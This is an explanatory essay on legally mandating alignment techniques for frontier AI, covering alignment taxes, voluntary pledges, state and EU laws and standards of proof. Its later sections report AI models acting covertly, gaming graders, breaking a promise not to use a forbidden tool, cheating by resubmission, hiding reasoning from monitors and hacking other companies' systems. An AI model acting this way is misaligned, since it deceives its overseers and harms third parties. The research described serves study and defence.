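# Legally requiring frontier AI developers to use a known alignment technique

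## The case for requiring a known technique, and its premises

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals, and keep to the limits, that their developers intend. An alignment technique is a method for doing this, usually one that a developer applies while training a model. Whether to require such a technique matters most for frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Several US laws set the threshold at training runs above 10^26 computing operations. If a technique reliably worked, a developer might still not use it. A government might then require it, as governments have required fire sprinklers and safety measures for boilers and aircraft.

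Existing research suggests what such a technique could look like. Language models learn from text that includes many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models pick up the behaviour they read about. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. For one model, they made about 1% of the training text invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in written scenarios. The model trained without the invented documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On a second set of questions, for which the team had produced no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. A choice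 between two written options is weak evidence of how a powerful system would act in the world, but a method of this type is specific enough that a law could try to name it.

### The alignment tax

Building an aligned system places an extra burden on a developer compared with building an unaligned one, and researchers call this burden the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, divides it into lost performance, development expenses such as researchers' time and computing, and the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready for release. Leike worries that a company in a competitive market may be unable to bear a large tax of any of these kinds, and delay is a particular problem when a rival isn't delaying too.

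Lost performance is the easiest of these to measure. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Write $J_r(\theta_0)$ for the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ for its performance afterwards. The change is

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0).$$

If $\Delta_r$ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax on reasoning.

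The drop in accuracy can be very large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) further trained a reasoning model of about 7 billion parameters on examples of short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and on one set of 500 mathematics problems from 81.4% to 10.2%. The team suspected that accuracy fell because people or other models had written the examples in a style foreign to the model. So they had the model rephrase the examples in its own words, filtered out the failures, and trained it on the result. Safety was then 96.3% and average accuracy 48.7%, a loss of 9 percentage points instead of 39.

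The drop in capability was smaller still in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, at most 4 points on average across seven benchmarks. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer would not have to retrain from scratch. Both experiments used models far smaller than a frontier model, so neither establishes how much capability a frontier developer would lose or how much extra training it would need.

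Reviewers of this literature disagree about whether the safety tax, a loss of usefulness, is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the available studies measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The second position is better because the tax isn't fixed. It fell by three quarters when one team rewrote its training examples.

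The reference entry *Alignment tax* traces the idea to a 2020 talk in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept it or coordinating groups of them to do so. Reducing it means favouring algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. The forum writers markovial and Dakara describe the extremes: with no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with a total tax, alignment destroys all performance and so is impossible in practice. They expect reality to lie in between. A legal mandate is a way of getting every developer to pay the tax. Rephrasing the training examples is a way of reducing it, and a lower tax means a legislature has to ask less of the industry.

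Some people in the field deny that alignment imposes a tax. They argue that a model that reliably does what its users want is a better product, so the market will reward alignment without help from the law. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it largely as an alignment method, and the leading companies all adopted it because it made their models far more useful. A related argument is that when a few very large firms make up the market, they can absorb a small tax anyway. On this view, governments should fund alignment research and leave the companies alone.

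This argument is right about failures that a paying customer notices, since a coding assistant that ignores instructions loses sales. It is much less convincing about rare failures that harm somebody else. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and a company that suffers such a break-in may not be the developer's customer. A mandate costs a diligent developer little where alignment pays for itself, so the dispute is about techniques that do not.

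### An invented example: the sample technique

An example with invented figures shows how a developer can decline a worthwhile technique without being foolish or malicious. The technique costs the developer $500 million and lowers the chance that the developer's model causes a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The developer has $50 billion in assets and can lose no more than that, however large the damage.

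| | Society as a whole | The developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected gain from the technique | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the technique | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net result | gain of $500 million | loss of $450 million |

The developer declines. Nineteen twentieths of the benefit would go to other people.

On the same figures, a mandate is useful only if the technique costs between $50 million and $1 billion. Below that range the developer would adopt it voluntarily, and above it society would be better off without it. Research that pushes the cost below $50 million would therefore make the law unnecessary. The case also depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction. Society breaks even at 0.05 points, and if the true reduction were 0.04, the law would force the developer to spend $500 million for a benefit of $400 million.

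Real developers have reasons beyond profit to adopt the technique. Their staff and owners have reputations and consciences, and would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. But competition discourages adoption, because a developer that alone pays for the technique also loses ground to its rivals, and countries face the same pressure. A court applying the ordinary negligence test would weigh much the same cost against the same expected harm, but only after the harm had happened.

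### How voluntary commitments have fared

A mandate would be unnecessary if developers voluntarily kept expensive promises. Anthropic made one of the best-known promises in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place once a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if Anthropic could not get the safeguards ready in time, it would pause both development and deployment.

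On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted the pledge. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently raised a similar concern that no single company could slow down without regulation.

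Anthropic (2026) credits its old policy with real achievements. It led the company to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced that level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. But it was hard to tell whether a model had reached a given capability level. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The safeguards for later levels also looked out of reach for one company acting alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters), which describes its highest security standard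 as "currently not possible". Under the new policy, Anthropic relies on published goals, which it grades itself against and does not treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was moderate, then withdrew it before the more demanding part took effect. The developer in the invented example would behave in roughly the same way, so this is evidence for a mandate. The trouble with the thresholds doesn't support a mandate in the same way, because a regulator would have no better tests than Anthropic's evaluators had.

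The competitor problem should be smaller for a joint promise, because rivals bind themselves together. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Microsoft's chief executive attended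 the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is too early to say whether they will meet these deadlines.

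Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks a public promise. That would be a real sanction, but it would apply only to what companies chose to promise. The Cato analysis itself questions how sustainable an opt-in arrangement is in the long term. The "Paris call for AI safety and security", an international pledge, has the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, along with Canada, France and four other countries, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

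### The argument in seven premises

The signed accord allows that its steps may one day become law, but those steps are controls and audits rather than training methods. No law found so far requires a particular alignment training method, although California, New York and the European Union already require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A mandate for a known technique would go further, and the argument for it depends on all of the following premises.

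1. **Researchers know a technique that works.** In the invented example this is the 0.1-point reduction, which the example simply assumes. In reality someone has to decide whether results like those of Tice and colleagues, from small models answering written questions, are good enough to bind an industry.
2. **A law can state it.** "Train the model on safety examples" describes both of the runs that Xie and colleagues compared, the one that cost 39 points of reasoning accuracy and the one that cost 9.
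3. **Outsiders can check compliance.** Training takes place on computers that the developer owns or rents, and an inspector who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell how the developer made it.
4. **Practice stays real once compulsory.** A developer that adopts a technique freely wants it to work. One that adopts it under orders may only want to pass the inspection.
5. **Regulators can keep the rule current.** The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Few legislatures could match that.
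6. **Enforcement comes in time.** After a $1 trillion loss, a court could recover at most the developer's $50 billion.
7. **The rule reaches everyone who matters.** A developer outside the rule keeps its risk, and saves $500 million that its competitors have to spend.

A premise can hold only in part. Suppose, using the sample figures, that each of the seven premises falls short enough to remove a tenth of the remaining benefit, while developers still pay the technique's full $500 million cost. The $1 billion benefit then shrinks to about $478 million, and the law does more harm than good. If each shortfall removes only a twentieth, about $698 million remains and the mandate is still worth having.

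## Requiring a technique, a result or a process

A legislature that wants frontier developers to train their models safely can require them to use a particular method, achieve a particular result, or work out their own plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) matches these options to three stages of a company's work: planning, acting, and the resulting outputs, some of which (pollution, injuries) affect the public. A technique standard applies at the acting stage and names the equipment or steps that the company must use. A performance standard applies to the outputs. It sets a level of safety and lets the company choose how to reach it. A process rule applies at the planning stage and requires the company to study its own hazards and write procedures to address them. Many process rules also require the company to follow those procedures.

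US meat inspection combines a process rule with performance standards. Under the process rule, the Department of Agriculture has since 1996 required each plant to identify the points where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point and keep records. The performance standards are maximum levels of E. coli and Salmonella, which the department sets. A rule telling every plant which machines to buy would be a technique standard.

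### The sample technique as three rules

Suppose that the $500 million sample technique consists of training a model on a large set of invented documents, as Tice and colleagues did. A drafter could turn it into law in three ways:

- Technique standard: "Before anyone uses a frontier model, its developer shall train it with the sample technique."
- Performance standard: "No developer shall use or release a frontier model that takes a harmful action in more than 1 in 1,000 of the regulator's test scenarios."
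- Process rule: "Each frontier developer shall assess the risk that its models act against their instructions, publish a plan for reducing that risk, and follow the plan."

To write the technique standard, the regulator must know that the technique works on every developer's models and which of its details matter. An inspector then checks the training record. A careless developer can obey the wording and get the details wrong, as in the more expensive of the two runs by Xie and colleagues. An unwilling developer can buy the cheapest documents that fit the definition, or apply the technique and then train the model further until the effect fades. The rule also costs honest developers money. Coglianese and Lazer warn that requiring a technology can remove the incentive to look for a cheaper one. If somebody found an equally good method that cost $40 million, the developer in the example would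 adopt it voluntarily, but would still have to spend the $500 million on the required one.

The performance standard asks less of the regulator's knowledge of training and much more of its ability to measure. An inspector tests the finished model. Nobody can count catastrophes in advance, so the test scenarios have to stand in for them, and even that substitute takes a lot of testing. If a model fails each independent scenario with probability $p$, its chance of passing $n$ in a row is

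$$(1-p)^n.$$

A regulator would need to test a model on about 3,000 scenarios without seeing a failure to be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like the ones in the test. A careless developer can pass if its model fails in situations the test doesn't cover, and a developer that doesn't want to comply can pass by training the model on the questions it expects.

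A regulator can write the process rule while knowing very little about alignment, but enforcing it takes more expertise, because an inspector has to judge whether the plan is any good as well as whether the company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, that found this problem in meat inspection. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' hazard plans. Under the process rule, a careless developer can copy a competitor's plan. An unwilling developer can avoid the sample technique without any trick, by studying it, finding that using it would lose the company $450 million, leaving it out of the plan and following the plan faithfully.

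### Rules that are hard to classify

Suppose the regulator's test used questions so close to the documents in the sample technique that only a model trained on those documents could pass. The law would mention only a score, but a developer that had made its model just as safe by another route would fail. A rule that such a developer couldn't comply with is in effect a technique standard, and it needs the same evidence that the technique works. Conversely, an order to "filter the training data" determines very little about what the developer does if any filter is allowed, even though it sounds like a technique standard.

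The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is a less obvious case. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill lets companies decide how to build these controls, and the shutdown standards that the department would publish would be voluntary. An inspector could test compliance by ordering a drill. The bill therefore sets a performance standard, but it applies to the company's controls, so a badly misaligned model would be lawful as long as those controls worked.

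The bill would require companies to report when a model interferes with a shutdown instruction or conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. If the department made those measures compulsory, the rule would move closer to a technique standard.

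In Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, a duty to label AI output is classified by its purpose. If the purpose is to inform the public, a law can prescribe the means, such as fixed wording in a fixed corner of every generated image, or the end, which is that viewers can tell the image is artificial. If the purpose is to make managers pay attention to what their company produces, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as an elementary process rule. The EU AI Act's labelling article mostly prescribes the end. Providers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it, but they can choose the marking method. A label shows where content came from but does not change the goals a model pursues.

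### What the existing laws require

California's law was the template for the US state laws. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database, chiefly requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The company must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

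Alignment failures clearly fall within this act. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control and contributes, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also deal with models that get around oversight inside the company. But the ten subjects include no training method, and the act sets no maximum level of risk, leaving the company to define its own thresholds.

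The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ten subjects almost word for word, but requires developers to cover them "in detail". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums were ten times higher before the legislature amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will be able to make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

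Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same core template. It mainly adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework but doesn't improve a weak framework.

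The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are similar. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because they all generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show compliance, calls for each signatory to write a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter lists filtering the training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, but only as examples of mitigations.

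China comes closest to naming a technique. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, requires providers to filter all training data before they use it. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy" content, providers may not use that source. The standard's assessment methods set a pass rate for the filtered data of 96% when people check at least 4,000 items of each type, and 98% when software checks at least a tenth of the data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the requirements in full.

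The finished model must also be tested on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of the 31 listed risks. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The last limit is sensible because, without it, a model that refused everything would pass the refusal test.

Even this standard does not require an alignment technique. It requires filtering but lets the provider choose among keywords, classifiers, human checks and other methods. It lists safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that people have labelled for safety, as a measure that providers "may" adopt, although an assessor checks the training records for evidence of some such measure. The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and, for sensitive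 services, inaccurate answers. They do not include a model deceiving its developer or escaping its control, which is the problem in this debate.

A seller's catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists the standard as "recommended". The binding rules are the government's Interim Measures of 2023, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document for those measures. The standard's introduction lists support for filing and registration among its uses, so a provider that has to file its service has good reason to meet the thresholds anyway. It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt that companies rushing to develop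 new models will heed such guidelines.

| Law or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Type of rule | Closest approach to a training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Process rule | Company describes its own mitigations |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Process rule | Company describes its own mitigations in detail |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Process rule with outside audit | As in California |
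| EU AI Act and the code's safety chapter | Act in force, code voluntary | Process rule | Code gives data filtering and refusal training as examples |
| China's Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Measures binding, standard recommended and used in filings | Mixture of all three | Standard requires data filtering, with safety fine-tuning optional |

### Whether process rules are enough

Legislators had good reasons to choose process rules. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a performance standard is practical where the government can measure the harm cheaply, and a technique standard where companies have similar operations and stable technology. Where neither is practical, they find a strong theoretical case for a process rule. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Regulators can't measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. The few frontier developers do build their models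 in broadly similar ways, which favours a technique standard, but the speed at which their methods change largely outweighs this.

Process rules also leave decisions to the people who know the most about the models. Different companies can try different methods, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves, because they see them as reasonable. If a law had required safety training early on, it might have made companies keep using a needlessly costly version of it.

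The objection is that each company sets its own bar. Coglianese and Lazer supply the means to test this, in a simple model of a company that has finished its plan and must decide whether to carry it out. Let $M$ be the company's payoff from carrying out the plan, and $P_2$ the penalty it expects if it doesn't. The company goes ahead only if

$$M > -P_2.$$

If using a technique saves the developer money, no penalty is necessary. The sample technique costs the developer $450 million, so the expected penalty for not using it has to exceed that amount. New York's maximum penalty for a single repeat violation is $3 million. A developer that promised in its framework to use the technique would therefore save $447 million by breaking the promise, even if it was certain to be caught. If it had left the technique out of its framework from the start, it would have no promise to break.

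A duty to follow one's own plan can discourage planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a $1 million saving, so the study is worth $100,000 to it before the cost of the study itself. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will then force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to a loss of $100,000 and the company does no study. A frontier developer under a similar duty has a reason to describe its intentions vaguely or to avoid looking too closely at expensive safety methods.

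Evidence from older industries fits the model. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects. That is a respectable result, but the state designed the planning to find reductions that made economic sense for the companies, and a facility that carried out only one project would count. Food processors have weaker incentives, because contamination is difficult to trace to one plant, and US rules require them to carry out their plans as well as write them. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can produce positive results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

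Defenders of the AI laws can point out that California makes frontier developers publish their frameworks, whereas Massachusetts keeps the companies' plans confidential. Publication lets employees, journalists and rivals compare the frameworks, and false statements about compliance are unlawful. The weakness is that a company can materially change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

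The case for process rules is persuasive while nobody knows a technique that works on frontier models, but it weakens as knowledge improves. A rule that lets developers choose their own mitigations will not reliably get them to use a known technique that costs them more than they gain from it.

A legislature could then keep the process rule and add the technique as a default, so that a developer must either use it or publish evidence that another method works at least as well. This would still allow the $40 million alternative, but the regulator would have to be able to judge the evidence, which brings back part of the measurement problem. California already has a modest starting point for such a rule, since it requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted the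 sample technique, every large developer would have to explain its approach to that standard, but could still decline to use the technique.

### Regulating companies or models

A related choice is whether duties should attach to each model or to the company that makes it. There is a good case for the company, because many of the relevant practices, such as guarding model weights, responding to incidents and controlling internal deployment, cover all of a developer's models at once. Rules based on the company are also less likely to become outdated. A rule triggered by 10^26 operations becomes less effective if developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing, and California has to review its definitions every year for reasons like this. New York's amendment moved toward regulating companies by replacing a computing test for "large" developers with a revenue test, although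 the act still applies only to developers that train a model above the computing threshold.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations has to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't need a framework. A technique mandate also has to cover individual models, not just the company, because the developer applies the technique to particular models. A company with excellent procedures could still train one model without the technique, and it might use that model internally and never release it.

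## When a technique counts as known

A mandate assumes a technique that works, and "it works" can mean four different things:

1. The technique lowers the rate of bad behaviour that researchers measure in tests.
2. It does the same in models more capable than the ones they tested.
3. It removes the cause of the behaviour, such as a goal the model picked up in training, as well as the visible symptom.
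4. A public authority can establish all this to the standard that a law sets.

The hypothetical $500 million technique lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so it has to work on future models and remove the causes of catastrophe, but almost all the published evidence is about test results on existing models. Boiler makers learned what worked partly from explosions, but a $1 trillion loss would be too harmful a way to learn whether an alignment technique works.

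### Two legal standards of proof

A legislature can require a technique by statute on whatever evidence it finds sufficient, but an agency usually has to meet a standard of proof. The standards in two American examples differ considerably.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its maker claims. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally looked for two such trials, and since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence. The manufacturer must supply the evidence but doesn't have to explain why the drug works, and a drug that helps only some patients can pass.

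For vehicles, the government has to justify its own rule. A federal safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court took "objective" to mean that a test gives the same result under the same conditions, and that results come from instruments rather than opinions. The court sent back a crash-protection standard because the agency had described the test dummy too loosely. It also held that the agency could require technology that the industry had not finished developing. But in *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), another appeals court suspended parts of a truck-brake standard that had in effect required antilock devices, because the devices had proved unreliable on the road.

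Alignment research can easily meet some of the drug standard. Researchers can train two copies of a small model that differ only in the technique, as Tice and colleagues did, which is a cleaner comparison than most clinical trials. But the patients in a trial resemble the patients who will later take the drug, whereas next year's model may be very different from this year's. Patients may also feel better just because they know they are getting a treatment, so trials use placebos. A model may similarly behave better because it recognises a test, and it is much harder to keep a model from guessing that it is being tested. The vehicle standard adds a repeatability problem, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time and another model often grades the answer.

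### Anti-scheming training

The best-known candidate is a method for training models against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described it in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, so that before acting they would reason about a written set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

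The team then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction for each. This is strong evidence that the method reduces bad behaviour in tests. Both models would still exceed the sample performance standard's limit of 1 in 1,000, although the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

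The researchers could not rule out that part of the reduction in covert actions came from the models' awareness that they might be in a test. The models often mentioned this possibility in their reasoning, and the researchers found in further experiments that this awareness made covert actions less common and its absence made them more common.

Later work by the same two organisations explains why that matters. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a model behaves well because of its own values or because it believes that a grader rewards good behaviour. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents claimed that graders reward a certain feature $f$ while another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other set reversed the two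 preferences. The difference in how often the copies produced the feature is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is what the grader rewards and $D$ is what the developer wants. If the first copy showed the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points, and the model would be following the grader over its developer.

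The team applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Because these versions had no safety training, the result doesn't show that anti-scheming training fails, but it does show how a model could get an excellent score for honesty and then behave differently where it expects no grading.

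### Automated alignment research

Anthropic's candidate is a method for finding alignment techniques. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to mitigate ten failures, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). The agents proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

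The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered on each benchmark $b$:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving results on only one benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

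For all ten failures, the best method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

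An early test on a frontier model was promising. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had been trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the 65% is not an independent check.

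Chen and colleagues covered ten failures for which researchers already had good tests. They call those tests proxies for what happens in real use, and they do not claim to have solved alignment. They did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer could apply one of these methods and then unintentionally undo its gains with further training.

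Even with better evidence, a regulator would have to decide what to require, because the agents chose different methods for different failures. Of their proposals against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while 95% of those against power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. The law would have to list ten recipes, or require developers to run the search and specify the tests that guide it.

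Those tests might not be objective in the sense of the *Chrysler* case. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Resubmitting was the only form of cheating that worked. A developer that had to meet a legal pass mark would also be tempted to resubmit.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns of a more serious problem for failures without good tests. It argues that much alignment research involves tasks that people find hard to judge, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A regulator relying on that research might believe that a technique worked when it didn't.

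### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

A reasoning model works through a problem in text called its chain of thought, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader reads the reasoning and marks down any mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Keeping the reasoning away from the grader removes this direct pressure to hide cheating. This protects one of the few ways to find out that a model is misaligned, though it doesn't align the model.

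*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why a model's written reasoning can be informative. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that has to write down intermediate steps to reason at length. A dangerous plan that needs long reasoning should therefore leave some trace in the text. That trace may be incomplete, and simpler harmful actions may leave none.

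OpenAI says it has a policy against grading the chain of thought, and it recommended the same to other developers in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Some evidence suggests that today's models are bad at disguising their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a study in which researchers asked models to control how they reasoned, for example by working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the other models stayed below 10%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate by up to four percentage points. The study tested whether models could disguise their reasoning when asked, and a model might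 still learn to do so through training.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning also doesn't ensure that the reasoning stays honest. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on three tasks and graded only the final output. For each task, they used one reward that matched the instructions and one that didn't. In the simplest task, the instructions set a word limit, and models received the flawed reward only for exceeding it. Across the tasks, models trained with the flawed rewards violated their instructions 87% of the time on average. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these violations. In the word-limit task, some models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote three times as many words as allowed.

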